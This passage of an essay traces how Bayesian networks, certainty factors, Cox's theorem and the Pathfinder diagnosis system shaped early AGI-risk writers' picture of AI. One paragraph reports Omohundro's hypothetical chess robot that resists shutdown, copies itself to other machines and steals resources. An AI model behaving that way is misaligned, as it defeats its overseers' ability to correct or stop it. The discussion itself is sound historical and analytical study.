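# Bayesian Networks, Rational Agents and the AI of the 1990s and 2000s as a Source of Early AGI Expectations

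## The question, the people and the basic ideas

From the late 1980s to about 2010, a large and respected part of artificial intelligence (AI) research treated an intelligent machine as one that holds beliefs of varying strength, revises them by the rules of probability when evidence arrives, and takes the action whose outcomes it expects to prefer. Later in that period, a handful of writers, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, began to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, could be catastrophic for humanity. The AGI in their writings is much like the machine in the research. Its degrees of belief are consistent with one another, and its aims take the form of a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how much the machine prefers it.

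Today's most capable AI systems are instead neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm changes those numbers until the network predicts human-written text well, and further training reinforces the answers and actions that the developers want. No engineer writes a utility function into such a system or lists its beliefs in a table of probabilities. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls modern AI "completely different" from the technology that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. She adds that mainstream researchers of the time shared his doubts about deep learning, the method behind today's networks.

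How much blame or credit the safety writers deserve for the early expectation depends partly on whether it was ordinary for its day. If they repeated a forecast that most experts would have made, we can learn little about their judgement from it, but we can learn more if they put it together from their own reading.

Their forecasts are easy to overstate, though. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement, with a utility function at its centre. He said that he did not care whether designers started from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He was predicting where a system ends up, so the success of neural networks does not refute him. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, traces to Omohundro and Yudkowsky an argument that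 AGIs will behave *as if* they maximise expected utility, whatever is inside them. In a 2013 discussion of strategy at Yudkowsky's institute, one participant thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasted this with the kind of system one would design from the ground up for safety (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). So at least some of the neat designs in this literature were proposals for what people ought to build.

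### The people

Judea Pearl, an engineer who moved into AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables and their dependences that make it practical for a computer to reason with many uncertain facts at once. Eric Horvitz, later of Microsoft Research, worked on programs that weigh the costs and benefits of their own actions. He told Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, that when Pearl spoke at the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1985, the field saw people who shared Pearl's outlook as outside the mainstream. Horvitz also described Pearl as a leader of a revolution that changed the discipline. Horvitz was part of that revolution and the article marked Pearl's Turing Award, so he had reason to praise Pearl. His account of the early reception is harder to discount,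 because insiders rarely gain by recalling that they were not taken seriously, although early rejection does make their later success a better story.

David Heckerman, a physician and computer scientist, built probabilistic programs for medical diagnosis and wrote a widely used tutorial on learning Bayesian networks from data. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the field's best-known textbook. It presents AI as the study of rational agents, systems that use what they have perceived and what they know to choose the action expected to do best by a given measure.

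The safety writers had more varied careers. Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had no formal education after high school. He formed the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and at first, as Collier notes, hoped to build a superintelligence, but he soon became concerned about the risks. From 2006 he blogged almost daily on Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. The rationalist community that formed around the two blogs took Bayesian reasoning as a standard for human thought. Yudkowsky's website separates his writing about human rationality, with probability theory and decision theory as its "formal math", from his work on AI. Omohundro is a physicist and computer scientist who had taught at the University of Illinois. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first full-length case for concern published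 by a major academic press.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Pearl publishes *Heuristics*, a book on search methods |
| 1985 | Researchers hold the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in Los Angeles |
| 1988 | Pearl publishes *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, on Bayesian networks |
| 1995 | Russell and Norvig publish the first edition of their textbook |
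| 2000 | Yudkowsky forms the Singularity Institute |
| 2005 | Bostrom becomes founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2006 | Overcoming Bias opens; LessWrong follows in 2009 |
| 2008 | Omohundro lectures in Memphis on the "basic AI drives" |
| 2012 | Pearl receives the Turing Award for 2011; a deep neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
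| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |

Whether the use of probability in AI was "mainstream" depends on the date. A researcher who used it was something of an outsider in 1985, but by the time Yudkowsky started his institute, the approach had a standard textbook.

### Bayes's rule

A Bayesian, or subjective, probability is a number between 0 and 1 that states how strongly an agent believes something. Bayes's rule fixes how that number should change when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

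P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given that E is true. P(H), the belief before the evidence, has the name "prior", and P(H | E), the belief afterwards, the name "posterior".

Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects it in 80% of those who have it but gives a false alarm in 10% of those who do not. Of every 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. Only 8 of the 107 people who test positive have the disease, so the probability that a person who tests positive has it is about 7.5%. Most people guess far higher because they focus on the 80% and forget how rare the disease is.

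The posterior can then serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence. Before any test the odds of disease are 1 to 99. A positive result is eight times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one (80% against 10%), so it moves the odds to 8 to 99. A second positive moves them to 64 to 99, a probability of about 39%. This second update is valid only if the two results are conditionally independent given whether the person is sick, meaning that once this is known, one result does not change the probability of the other. If something harmless in the patient's blood sets off the test every time, the second positive adds almost nothing.

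An agent that applied the rule to everything would need a probability for every way the world could be. Bostrom describes such an agent, which begins with a prior over all "possible worlds" that gives simpler worlds more weight. Each observation rules out some worlds, and the agent sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest so that the total is again 1. In the medical example, a positive test likewise rules out 893 of the 1,000 people the patient might have been, leaving the probability spread over the other 107.

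Nobody can build an agent that fully meets the Bayesian ideal. As an illustration, Bostrom considers only the possible worlds that contain a single computer monitor of a million pixels, each either on or off. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 such worlds, a number about 301,000 digits long. That is far more than the number of computations anyone expects the observable universe ever to perform. He therefore presents AI as a search for shortcuts that approximate this ideal using no more computation than a real computer can perform.

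A set of probabilities is "coherent" if together they obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives both rain and a dry day tomorrow a probability of 0.6 is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1, and can lose money as a result. That person would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. Buying both costs $1.20, but only one will pay out, so the buyer is certain to lose 20 cents.

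### Utility and expected utility

Beliefs alone do not tell an agent what to do. It also needs preferences, and a utility function expresses them as numbers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is the action, s runs over the outcomes, and U(s) is the utility of an outcome.

An agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying one is a small nuisance, so it has utility 0.8 whether or not it rains. Going without one has utility 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore takes the umbrella, even though the day will probably be dry.

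If a better forecast cuts the chance of rain to 10%, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.9 and the agent's decision changes. The forecast alters its probabilities but not its utilities. This separation of beliefs from preferences is a large part of what the early safety writers meant when they spoke of an AI that has goals.

Some sets of preferences do not fit any utility function. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. A utility function that matched these preferences would have to give Memphis a higher value than itself. The traveller will keep going round the three cities, using fuel and always returning to where he started. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, it chooses as though it were maximising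 the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem takes the probabilities in the gambles as given. Leonard Savage, and later Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, extended it to agents with subjective probabilities.

### Three accounts of where the picture came from

The *extrapolation claim* is that the early safety writers formed their picture of AGI by extrapolating from the mainstream AI of their day. The *idiosyncrasy claim* is that the picture came from the rationalist community's own interests and reading. The *common-source claim* is that mainstream AI and the safety writers both drew on the probability and decision theory of the mid-twentieth century, so their ideas would be similar even if neither had copied the other.

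RationalWiki's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* claims that his idea of AGI "differs starkly" from the mainstream one because he expects a machine that runs on decision theory or some form of Bayesian logic. Its evidence is a dialogue between Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, and the AGI researcher Pei Wang. Wang is an odd choice to represent the mainstream, since he built his own reasoning system on the view that probability theory is the wrong foundation. The article also concedes that the AI field had tried Bayesian logic, and objects only that it does not scale, so the idea was hardly Yudkowsky's alone. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* applies the word "idiosyncratic" to his vision of the Singularity, the expected upheaval when machines surpass people. A reader can find that vision eccentric without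 finding Bayesian reasoning strange.

The safety writers' own accounts support the common-source claim. Omohundro took his central theorem from economics and credited von Neumann and Aumann. Bostrom notes that AI, epistemology, the philosophy of science, economics and statistics all use essentially the same notion of an optimal agent. Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist with no stake in the dispute over AGI, tells a similar story in his book *The Irrational Decision*. According to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2026), the story begins with mathematicians of the 1940s who set out to design computers that could act as ideal rational agents. Reboot's review of the book, *How We Became (Ir)rational*, follows the idea from early optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest adequate diet, to machine learning and popular advice on thinking in probabilities. If Recht is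 right, people in many fields drew on the same source, so a resemblance between any two of them is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

The extrapolation claim asks the most of the evidence, because it needs three premises to hold together:

1. Mainstream AI held this view of intelligence.
2. The safety writers learned it there.
3. The features they gave to AGI are features of that view.

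Bostrom's history of AI offers evidence both for and against the claim that the mainstream held the view. He calls the perfect Bayesian agent the ideal behind the whole field and sees Bayesian networks as a reflection of it. He also reports that neural networks and genetic algorithms caused much of the excitement of the 1990s, and that researchers had published more than 150,000 papers on neural networks. He reconciles the two by arguing that many neural networks perform a standard statistical calculation, so somebody could work on them every day and still accept the Bayesian agent as the ideal. His account alone cannot settle how many people did, because he is one of the writers whose picture is in dispute.

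It is even less clear whether the safety writers learned the view from AI. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a book on probability by the physicist E. T. Jaynes as the decisive influence, though he also read Pearl.

Some of the features match closely. Probabilistic belief and a utility function are in the textbooks, but Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources, is not. He derived its behaviour from the theory of expected utility plus an assumption that the robot can model and rewrite itself. The derivation has a gap, which the post *AI prediction case study 5* points out. The theorem shows what happens to an agent that fails to maximise expected utility, but does not directly show that an AI will be driven to become one that does. The idea of a machine that designs better machines is older. The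 statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965 under the name "intelligence explosion". Good was also one of the leading Bayesians of his generation, which makes it harder to keep the three claims apart.

These explanations are compatible, since each can be true of a different idea. The utility function could have come from economics, which both sides had read, while the belief that machines should handle uncertainty with probability came from Pearl's side of AI. Yudkowsky could have got his stronger conviction, that probability theory is a law binding every possible mind, from Jaynes and passed it on to his readers. Omohundro's short lecture combines sources in this way. He took the theorem from economists, presented it to AI researchers, and drew from it a conclusion about chess robots that neither group had taught him.

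## How probability entered AI, and how Bayesian networks work

When David Heckerman joined Stanford's AI programme in the early 1980s, his teachers told him that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty. Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, recalls being surprised, since he had just spent six years studying physics, where probability is essential.

His teachers had reasons. Researchers had written probabilistic programs for medical diagnosis since about 1960, and *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) reports that some had diagnosed more accurately than experienced physicians. But the programs dealt with small problems and treated all findings as conditionally independent given the disease. A patient with a fever is likely to be sweating too, whatever the disease, so a program that treats fever and sweating as independent evidence counts one fact twice. One group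 of researchers found that a program became less accurate as they added findings, and traced the decline to this kind of error.

Dropping the assumption looked impossible. A full description of n yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of their 2^n combinations, or 2^n − 1 numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1 and the last follows from the rest. One disease and twenty findings need about two million numbers. No doctor could estimate that many, and no computer could store the numbers needed for a hundred findings. In the early 1970s most people who built medical programs gave up on probability and looked for less demanding methods.

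### MYCIN's certainty factors

The best-known substitute came from MYCIN, a Stanford program of the mid-1970s that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". The doctors who supplied the rules used phrases like "lends credence to", so the program needed a way to represent rules that hold only to some degree. MYCIN's builders at first meant to use probabilities, as they explain in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, but gradually turned away from them and settled on the certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. A value of 1 means the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 means it disproves it, and 0 means it has no bearing on it.

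When two rules bear on the same hypothesis with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them like this:

- both positive: x + y − xy
- opposite signs: (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

Suppose that someone's love of parties supports the hypothesis that he is an extrovert, with a factor of 0.8, and his liking for solo backpacking counts against it, with a factor of −0.5. The combined factor is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If another rule links being an extrovert to doing social work with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN multiplies 0.6 by 0.4 and gets 0.24 for social work. An expert has to supply only one number per rule and can add a rule without changing the others.

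MYCIN's formula for conflicting evidence corrected a flaw in its original method, which kept a running total of the evidence on each side and subtracted the total against from the total in favour. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999, and then one opposing rule of strength 0.8 cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored results below 0.2, so a single piece of negative evidence could cancel any amount of positive evidence. For the same evidence, the new formula gives a result above 0.99.

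MYCIN's recommendations compared well with those of experts, but this is weak evidence for certainty factors, which became, in the words of the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*, "the standard approach" in rule-based systems. In 1979 William Clancey and Gregory Cooper, two members of the Stanford group, reran ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded. When they allowed only the sizes 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the recommended treatment stayed the same in nine of the ten cases. With only 0, 1/2 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the treatment changed in just three. One antibiotic kills many organisms, so MYCIN's numbers could be quite wrong and it could still prescribe the right drug. Its builders accepted that there would be reason to doubt the method if the program had needed to name a single best diagnosis.

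Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital had already compared certainty factors with probability theory in 1976, in a paper reprinted as *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, and found problems with the original definition. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013), first presented in 1985, shows that under this definition a doctor's conclusion can depend on the order in which test results arrive, which it should not. MYCIN's builders had defined a positive factor as the fraction of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers, and a negative factor as the fraction of the distance to zero. If a diagnosis has a starting probability of 0.4, and one finding has a factor of 0.7 and another −0.5, adding them in that order raises the probability to 0.82 and then lowers it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls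 to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

Heckerman kept the builders' requirements, for instance that order should not matter, and looked for a quantity that met them. He found one in the *likelihood ratio*, which states how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

L = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

certainty factor = (L − 1) / (L + 1)

Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true has L = 1 and a factor of 0. The factor approaches 1 as L grows without limit, and it is −1 when L = 0. The medical test in the Bayes's rule example has L = 8, so a positive result has a factor of 7/9, or 0.78. Two independent positive results have a combined L of 8 × 8 = 64, which gives a factor of 0.97, while MYCIN's own formula gives 0.95. Richard Duda, a designer of the mineral-exploration program PROSPECTOR, had noticed the similarity earlier but thought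 it was only approximate. Heckerman soon proved that every measure satisfying the requirements must be a rescaled likelihood ratio.

His analysis also showed that certainty factors require the findings to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second assumption generally fails when there are three or more competing diseases, because "not disease A" is then a mixture of B and C, and a finding that rules out B changes which findings to expect next. So people who had abandoned probability partly to avoid false independence assumptions had adopted a method that could need even stronger ones. MYCIN's formula for chains of rules was worse, since it has no probabilistic interpretation at all. If the program learns only that someone likes solo backpacking, it draws no conclusion about whether they are a social worker, although evidence that someone is not an extrovert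 ought to make social work less likely.

### The dispute of 1984 to 1988

Heckerman says that Pearl and Peter Cheeseman started the open argument over probability in AI at the 1984 conference of the AAAI, the main American society for AI. The following year, in *In Defense of Probability* (1985), Cheeseman claimed that the many schemes for handling uncertainty in AI were unnecessary because "probability is all that is needed". He thought his opponents defined probability too narrowly, as a long-run frequency, which cannot apply to a question that arises only once. He defined it as a measure of belief in a given context, which can apply to such questions, so other formalisms are not needed for them. In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), he applied this view to fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be true to a degree, and argued that fuzzy logic represents uncertainty in just the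 way that probability does.

A few opponents objected on principle, including Lotfi Zadeh, who had invented fuzzy logic, and Glenn Shafer, who had developed a theory of evidence in which support for a set of hypotheses need not be divided among its members. Heckerman says most of the others thought the probabilistic approach was impractical for large problems. When he presented his result on certainty factors at the first Uncertainty in AI conference in 1985, the supporters of probability welcomed it, but a year later the critics were still in the majority. Defenders of probability therefore had to show that it was the right standard, for which the strongest available argument was already forty years old, and that computers could use it.

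### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued that any sensible system of degrees of belief must be probability theory in disguise. Write b(x | y) for the degree of belief in x given y. In the version that Heckerman presents, the argument has three premises:

1. A degree of belief is a single real number.
2. The belief in "x and y" depends only on b(x | y) and b(y), through some function g that is continuous and increases with both.
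3. The belief in "not x" depends only on the belief in x, through some continuous function that falls as the belief in x rises.

The proof works out the belief that three statements, x, y and z, are all true in two ways. One joins y and z and then adds x, and the other joins x and y and then adds z. Both must give the same answer, so g(u, g(v, w)) = g(g(u, v), w). The mathematician János Aczél showed that any continuous, increasing function with this property is addition on some altered scale, and it is therefore multiplication on another, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. After rescaling, the belief in "x and y" equals the belief in x given y times the belief in y, which is the product rule of probability. A similar argument from the third premise gives P(not x) = 1 − P(x).

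Cox's theorem allows beliefs to be measured on different scales. Someone who states beliefs as odds uses different formulas from someone who states them as percentages, but each can translate into the other's terms. Cox claimed that every system that meets the premises can be translated into probability in the same way.

The condition that g increase with both beliefs excludes a real competitor to probability. One could take the belief in "x and y" to be the smaller of the two beliefs, much as fuzzy logic does. That rule is continuous and gives the same answer in either order, but raising the larger belief leaves the result unchanged. Cox's original version excluded it by requiring g to be twice differentiable. Joseph Halpern found a deeper problem. In *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011), first published in 1996, he constructs a system with finitely many possibilities that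 meets Cox's conditions but is not probability on another scale. The theorem's proof needs the equation for g to hold across a whole range of numbers, but a finite set of statements, which is what most AI programs deal with, tests it only at finitely many points.

Cox's defenders have replied with better versions of the theorem. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) describes how later writers made his hidden requirements explicit and weakened some of them. Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem*, agree that the original assumptions were inadequate, and prove the result from different assumptions that do not include continuity. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, also lists sufficient assumptions, but considers all of them strong and arguably not natural.

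The first premise seems to me the most important one to question, and repairing the proof does not help with it. *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009), which defends Cox's approach, admits that a reader must already accept that beliefs come in numerical degrees that anyone can compare, and Shafer's supporters do not accept this. A gambler who knows that two boxers are evenly matched and one who has never heard of either might both say 0.5, and a single number does not show this difference in knowledge. A Bayesian can answer that the two gamblers would respond differently to new evidence. That is a good defense of the premise, but the theorem does not supply it.

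Davis, in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, raises a more practical objection. Such theorems show only that some probabilistic model of a problem exists, not that a useful one does. In 1985 the critics doubted that useful models existed.

### What a Bayesian network is

Pearl argued that nobody needs the giant table, because most things in the world directly influence only a few others. In *A Constraint-Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning*, a paper from 1985, Pearl (2013) calls the difficulty of storing the table a "mathematical fiction".

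A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from one variable, the parent, to another that depends on it directly. The arrows may not form a cycle. Every variable has a small table that gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

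The rules of probability always allow us to write a joint probability as a product in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones. A Bayesian network simplifies this product by assuming that most of the earlier variables make no difference once we know the parents, so we can leave them out. The designer makes this assumption by omitting arrows, and it can be false.

The standard example, which Russell and Norvig's textbook made famous, is a burglar alarm. A burglary will almost certainly set it off, and an earthquake sometimes will. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to call if they hear it. John sometimes mistakes the telephone ringing for the alarm, and Mary sometimes misses the alarm because she likes loud music.

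| Variable | Parents | Probability that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | none | 0.002 |
| Alarm | Burglary, Earthquake | 0.95 after both; 0.94 after a burglary only; 0.29 after an earthquake only; 0.001 after neither |
| John calls | Alarm | 0.90 if it rings; 0.05 if not |
| Mary calls | Alarm | 0.70 if it rings; 0.01 if not |

The network needs ten numbers, compared with 31 for the full table of five yes-or-no variables. For 30 such variables, each with at most five parents, a network needs at most 960 numbers, while the full table needs over a billion.

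The direction of the arrows affects how compact the network is. In principle the designer can take the variables in any order, but a careless order may link every pair of variables. Heckerman advises drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects, because people find causes easy to name and the resulting diagram usually shows all the independence among the variables.

Two variables can be related even if no arrow connects them. John's call raises the probability that Mary will call from 1.2% to 4.0%, because it makes the alarm more likely. Once we know whether the alarm rang, John's call no longer changes the probability of Mary's. Pearl gave a general test for finding such independences in the diagram. Two variables are independent, given what we know, if every path between them is blocked. A known variable in the middle of a chain, or a known common cause, blocks a path, but a common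 effect blocks it only as long as we know nothing about that effect or its consequences.

### Working out a belief

Suppose that both neighbours call. How probable is a burglary?

If the alarm rang, the probability of both calls is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. If it did not, it is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Next we need the probability of the alarm with and without a burglary, allowing for earthquakes:

- with a burglary: 0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.94 = 0.94002
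- without one: 0.002 × 0.29 + 0.998 × 0.001 = 0.001578

The probability of both calls is therefore

- with a burglary: 0.94002 × 0.63 + 0.05998 × 0.0005 = 0.59224
- without one: 0.001578 × 0.63 + 0.998422 × 0.0005 = 0.001493

Multiplying by the prior probabilities, 0.001 and 0.999, gives 0.000592 and 0.001492. The probability of a burglary is therefore 0.000592 / 0.002084, or about 0.284. The two calls have raised it from one in a thousand to more than one in four, but a burglary is still less likely than not. John's call alone would have raised it only to 1.6%, because he also calls on one in twenty evenings when the alarm has not sounded.

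Once we know that the alarm rang, the probability of a burglary is 0.374. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability drops to 0.003. The earthquake accounts for the alarm, so the alarm is no longer much of a reason to suspect a burglar. Pearl calls this "explaining away". It happens even though earthquakes and burglaries are independent until we hear about the alarm.

Certainty factors cannot reproduce this pattern. Without news of an earthquake, the alarm is about 596 times as likely after a burglary as without one, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.997. After an earthquake, the ratio is only 3.3 and the factor 0.53. MYCIN's rules are modular, which made them convenient to write, but it also means that a rule leading from the alarm to a burglary has a single fixed factor whatever else the program has learned. Adding a rule that treats an earthquake as evidence against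 burglary does not help, because an earthquake without an alarm is not evidence against burglary.

### The cost of inference

Pearl and his student Jin Kim found a fast way to compute all the beliefs at once in networks where at most one path joins any two variables. The program sends a message, which is a short list of numbers, along every link in each direction. A message going up from effect to cause gives the probability of the evidence below for each value of the cause. A message going down from cause to effect gives the probabilities of the cause's values given the evidence above and to the side.

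The intermediate figures in the burglary calculation are such messages. John's node passes up 0.90 and 0.05, and Mary's passes up 0.70 and 0.01. The alarm node multiplies them, combines the result with its own table and the earthquake probabilities coming down, and passes 0.59224 and 0.001493 to the burglary node. There the program multiplies by the prior and rescales the result to add up to 1. Some researchers had feared an endless loop in which a stronger belief in a cause would strengthen the belief in its effects, which would strengthen the belief in the cause again. Pearl avoided this by excluding from each message whatever had arrived over the same link. The messages settle in a time proportional to the longest path in the network.

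The method breaks down when a network contains loops. If Mary also felt earthquakes and called because of them, news of her call would reach the earthquake node by two routes, and the program would count it as two pieces of evidence. Pearl expected that messages in such a network would circulate and probably never settle on a coherent answer.

His book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) set out the theory, from the test for independence to message passing, and gave two exact ways to handle loops. One merges several variables into a single node until no loop remains. The other fixes a variable on the loop at each of its possible values in turn, runs message passing for each, and averages the answers. With either method the work can grow exponentially. For example, merging ten yes-or-no variables makes a node with 1,024 values.

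In 1990 Gregory Cooper, who had helped to test MYCIN's certainty factors, proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so probably no method can avoid such growth in every case. A fast method for all networks would also give a fast method for a huge family of problems for which nobody knows one. The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle might be whether any choice of true and false for p, q and r satisfies the formula "(p or q) and (not p or r)". In the network, p, q and r are independent coin flips, each part of the formula has its own node, and a last node is true if all the parts are true. The last node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the formula has a solution, so a program that could always compute that probability quickly could solve all such puzzles quickly.

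This result concerns the worst case. Many networks used in practice have few loops or small ones, and exact methods handle them well. For the rest, a program can approximate, for instance by simulation. For the alarm network, it could use the tables to generate many thousands of random evenings, keep those on which both neighbours called, and count the burglaries. Only about two evenings in a thousand would qualify, so better methods hold the evidence fixed and weight each simulated evening by how well it fits. The user can stop at any time with a usable answer, and quadrupling the number of samples halves the typical error. Approximation makes many large networks usable, but rare events need many samples, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even guaranteeing a rough answer is NP-hard.

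### Learning a network from data

Most early networks came from interviews with experts. Where records exist, a program can fill in the tables by counting. If the alarm rang on 50 nights and John called on 46 of them, it estimates the probability that John calls when the alarm rings as 46/50, or 0.92. A Bayesian would start from a prior, say one worth ten nights of experience at 0.90, and get (9 + 46) / (10 + 50), or 0.917. The more nights there are, the less the prior matters. When some entries are missing, the program can guess them from its current tables, recount, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

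Finding the arrows is harder because there are 29,281 possible networks on five variables and more than four billion billion on ten. Programs therefore usually search by adding, removing or reversing one arrow at a time and keeping changes that improve a score. An extra arrow never makes the fit to past data worse, so the score must measure more than fit. In 1992 Cooper and Edward Herskovits published a Bayesian score that averages over all the numbers the tables might contain. A network with many arrows could have produced many different sets of data, so each set is less probable under it, and it scores highest only if the extra arrows improve the fit enough to make up for this.

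Data of this kind often don't determine the direction of an arrow. If the only two variables are rain and wet grass, "rain causes wet grass" and "wet grass causes rain" fit the data equally well. To choose between them, the program needs an experiment, more variables or a person's knowledge of the world.

### Pathfinder

By the mid-1980s the critics' best remaining argument against probability was that nobody had used it to build a successful expert system. Shortliffe, who had created certainty factors and was supervising Heckerman, held this view until Pathfinder changed his mind. Heckerman and Horvitz built Pathfinder with Bharat Nathwani, a specialist at the University of Southern California, to help pathologists identify diseases from slides of lymph-node tissue. General pathologists disagreed with specialists on as many as half of such cases, and mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a harmless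 infection could be fatal.

Heckerman argued that programs that imitate experts also imitate their mistakes, and that a program should instead combine an expert's knowledge according to the rules of probability. He was a mainstream AI researcher using probability theory as a standard for correcting human judgement, as the rationalist community later did for thinking in general.

The early versions of Pathfinder assumed that all findings were independent given the disease. Even so, in a comparison that Heckerman ran, this simple model diagnosed more accurately than certainty factors or Shafer's theory. Testing also showed that Nathwani had given a probability of zero to many findings that were merely rare in a disease. Under Bayes's rule, a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the later evidence, and more than one case in ten was misdiagnosed as a result. Nathwani also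 found it easier to compare one finding across all the diseases than to go through all the findings for one disease. So he redid all the estimates.

Pathfinder IV dropped the assumption of independence. It covered 63 diseases and 108 findings, and its tables held 74,854 numbers. At first Heckerman and Nathwani could not draw the network. When Heckerman asked whether one finding would change Nathwani's expectation of another, he sometimes got replies like "I've never thought about these two features at the same time before", which Geiger and Heckerman (2013) quote in *Advances in Probabilistic Reasoning*. Nathwani thought in pairs of diseases that a doctor might confuse, and fewer than a fifth of the findings mattered for any given pair. Heckerman therefore had him draw a small network for each pair of similar diseases, and wrote software that joined them into one. To estimate the probabilities,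 Nathwani grouped diseases in which a finding was equally likely and gave one set of probabilities per group. This left 13,736 numbers to estimate, which took 39 hours. Drawing the network took another 35 hours.

To test it, Heckerman took 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A general pathologist who had trained with him examined the slides and entered what she saw into both Pathfinder IV and Pathfinder III, the last version to assume independence. Nathwani then rated each program's list of probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which program had produced it. The average rating was 8.94 for Pathfinder IV and 7.99 for Pathfinder III, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. In eight of the twelve cases where Pathfinder IV did much better, the links between findings had contributed to the improvement.

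Heckerman also wanted to know whether the improvement mattered to patients. He asked Nathwani to imagine having each disease and receiving each possible diagnosis, and to state how great a risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to escape that situation. Heckerman measured this risk in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. The average loss from a less than ideal diagnosis was 340 micromorts per case with Pathfinder III and 16 with Pathfinder IV. At the price Nathwani put on his own risk of death, the improvement was worth about $6,000 per patient, so three patients would repay the extra work on the network. The figure is uncertain because all the loss came from fewer than ten results. The old version's best diagnosis matched the ideal one in 47 of the 53 cases, and the new version's in 50. There was an 8% probability that the difference in losses was due to chance.

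The test shows that a large probabilistic network was possible and that representing the links between findings improved it. It does not show how often Pathfinder was right, because the ideal diagnosis was Nathwani's own judgement from the list of findings, and the network contained his beliefs. Heckerman did not use the patient's true disease because, in a separate study, a non-specialist's misreadings of the slides had hidden any difference between the two versions. He also did not compare doctors who used the program with doctors who did not. Still, Shortliffe wrote in his foreword to the book that the work had convinced him that formal probabilistic methods were practical. He had good reason to praise a student, but this conclusion also meant giving up the main argument for his own invention.

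Pathfinder's running times illustrate Cooper's theorem. The program updated all the disease probabilities in under a second for most findings, but took almost 20 minutes for one large cluster of related findings about cells.

### What the designer has to supply

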